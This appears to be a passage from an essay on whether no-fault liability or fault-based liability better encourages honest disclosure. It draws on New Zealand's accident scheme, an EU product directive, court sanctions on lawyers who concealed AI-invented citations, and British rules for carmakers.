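Some people favour liability without blame because they think it encourages honesty. When compensation depends on negligence, an engineer who writes that her team skipped a test may be giving the other side its best evidence, so the company's lawyers will want her to write less. If the company has to pay whether or not it was careless, her admission does much less harm to its case, and other engineers can learn from it. New Zealand has applied this idea to accidents since 1974. A public scheme compensates injured people, including many patients harmed by treatment, and in return they mostly give up the right to sue. A doctor there can explain a mistake to her patient without inviting a claim for damages, although she may still have to face a disciplinary body.

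The argument is weaker for the European directive, because a company pays only if its product was defective. An engineer who discovers that the software mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road has found a defect that would make her company liable. She can admit without fear that her team was careless, but her employer has a great deal to fear from her report. The directive therefore needs its rules on evidence. A company that refuses a court order to hand over relevant documents may face a presumption that its product was defective.

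A system based on fault can also reward honesty. When the lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* found the false citations, one told the court they were typographical errors, and the other denied three times that anyone had used AI before admitting it was possible. The Ninth Circuit suspended both for six months and fined them $2,500 each. It said it might have been more lenient if they had told the truth when they first asked to correct the brief. The Fifth Circuit (2026) had fined another lawyer the same amount that February, partly because she had not been forthcoming about her use of AI. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach but penalized only two. As Keckley reports in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (2026), the third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

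A promise of leniency works best if people expect to be caught. The government's lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* did not point out the invented cases in their reply, and a lawyer who thinks nobody will check may prefer to stay silent.

Liability without blame still gives a company a reason to be careful, provided the company pays the whole cost of the harm it does. The usual objection is that a company that has to pay however careful it was may see no point in being careful, but care reduces the harm it has to pay for. Suppose a further round of testing would cost a carmaker €1 million and prevent accidents that would otherwise cost it €3 million in compensation. The carmaker saves €2 million by testing, even if no court would have found it negligent for not testing.

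The objection is stronger when someone else bears the loss. An insurer that charges careful and careless companies the same premium removes most of the reason to test. So does a law that excludes the harm in question, as the directive excludes lost benefits. The engineers who decide how much to test do not pay the compensation themselves, so they may care more about a colleague's criticism than about the company's insurance bill.

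Payment without blame can also start to look like an ordinary expense. In the 1943 decision that Burger followed in *Park*, the Supreme Court observed that Congress did not want food companies to treat penalties as a "license fee" for doing illegal business. A company that budgets for a number of injuries each year and pays promptly for each may be honest about all of them and still be doing something it should stop.

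But a legislature can require payment regardless of fault and still assign blame. Under the British rules, the insurer pays the injured cyclist's family whether or not anyone was careless. The carmaker still commits an offence if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information it should have disclosed. Its engineers can admit an honest mistake without increasing the family's claim, and they have good reason not to hide one.
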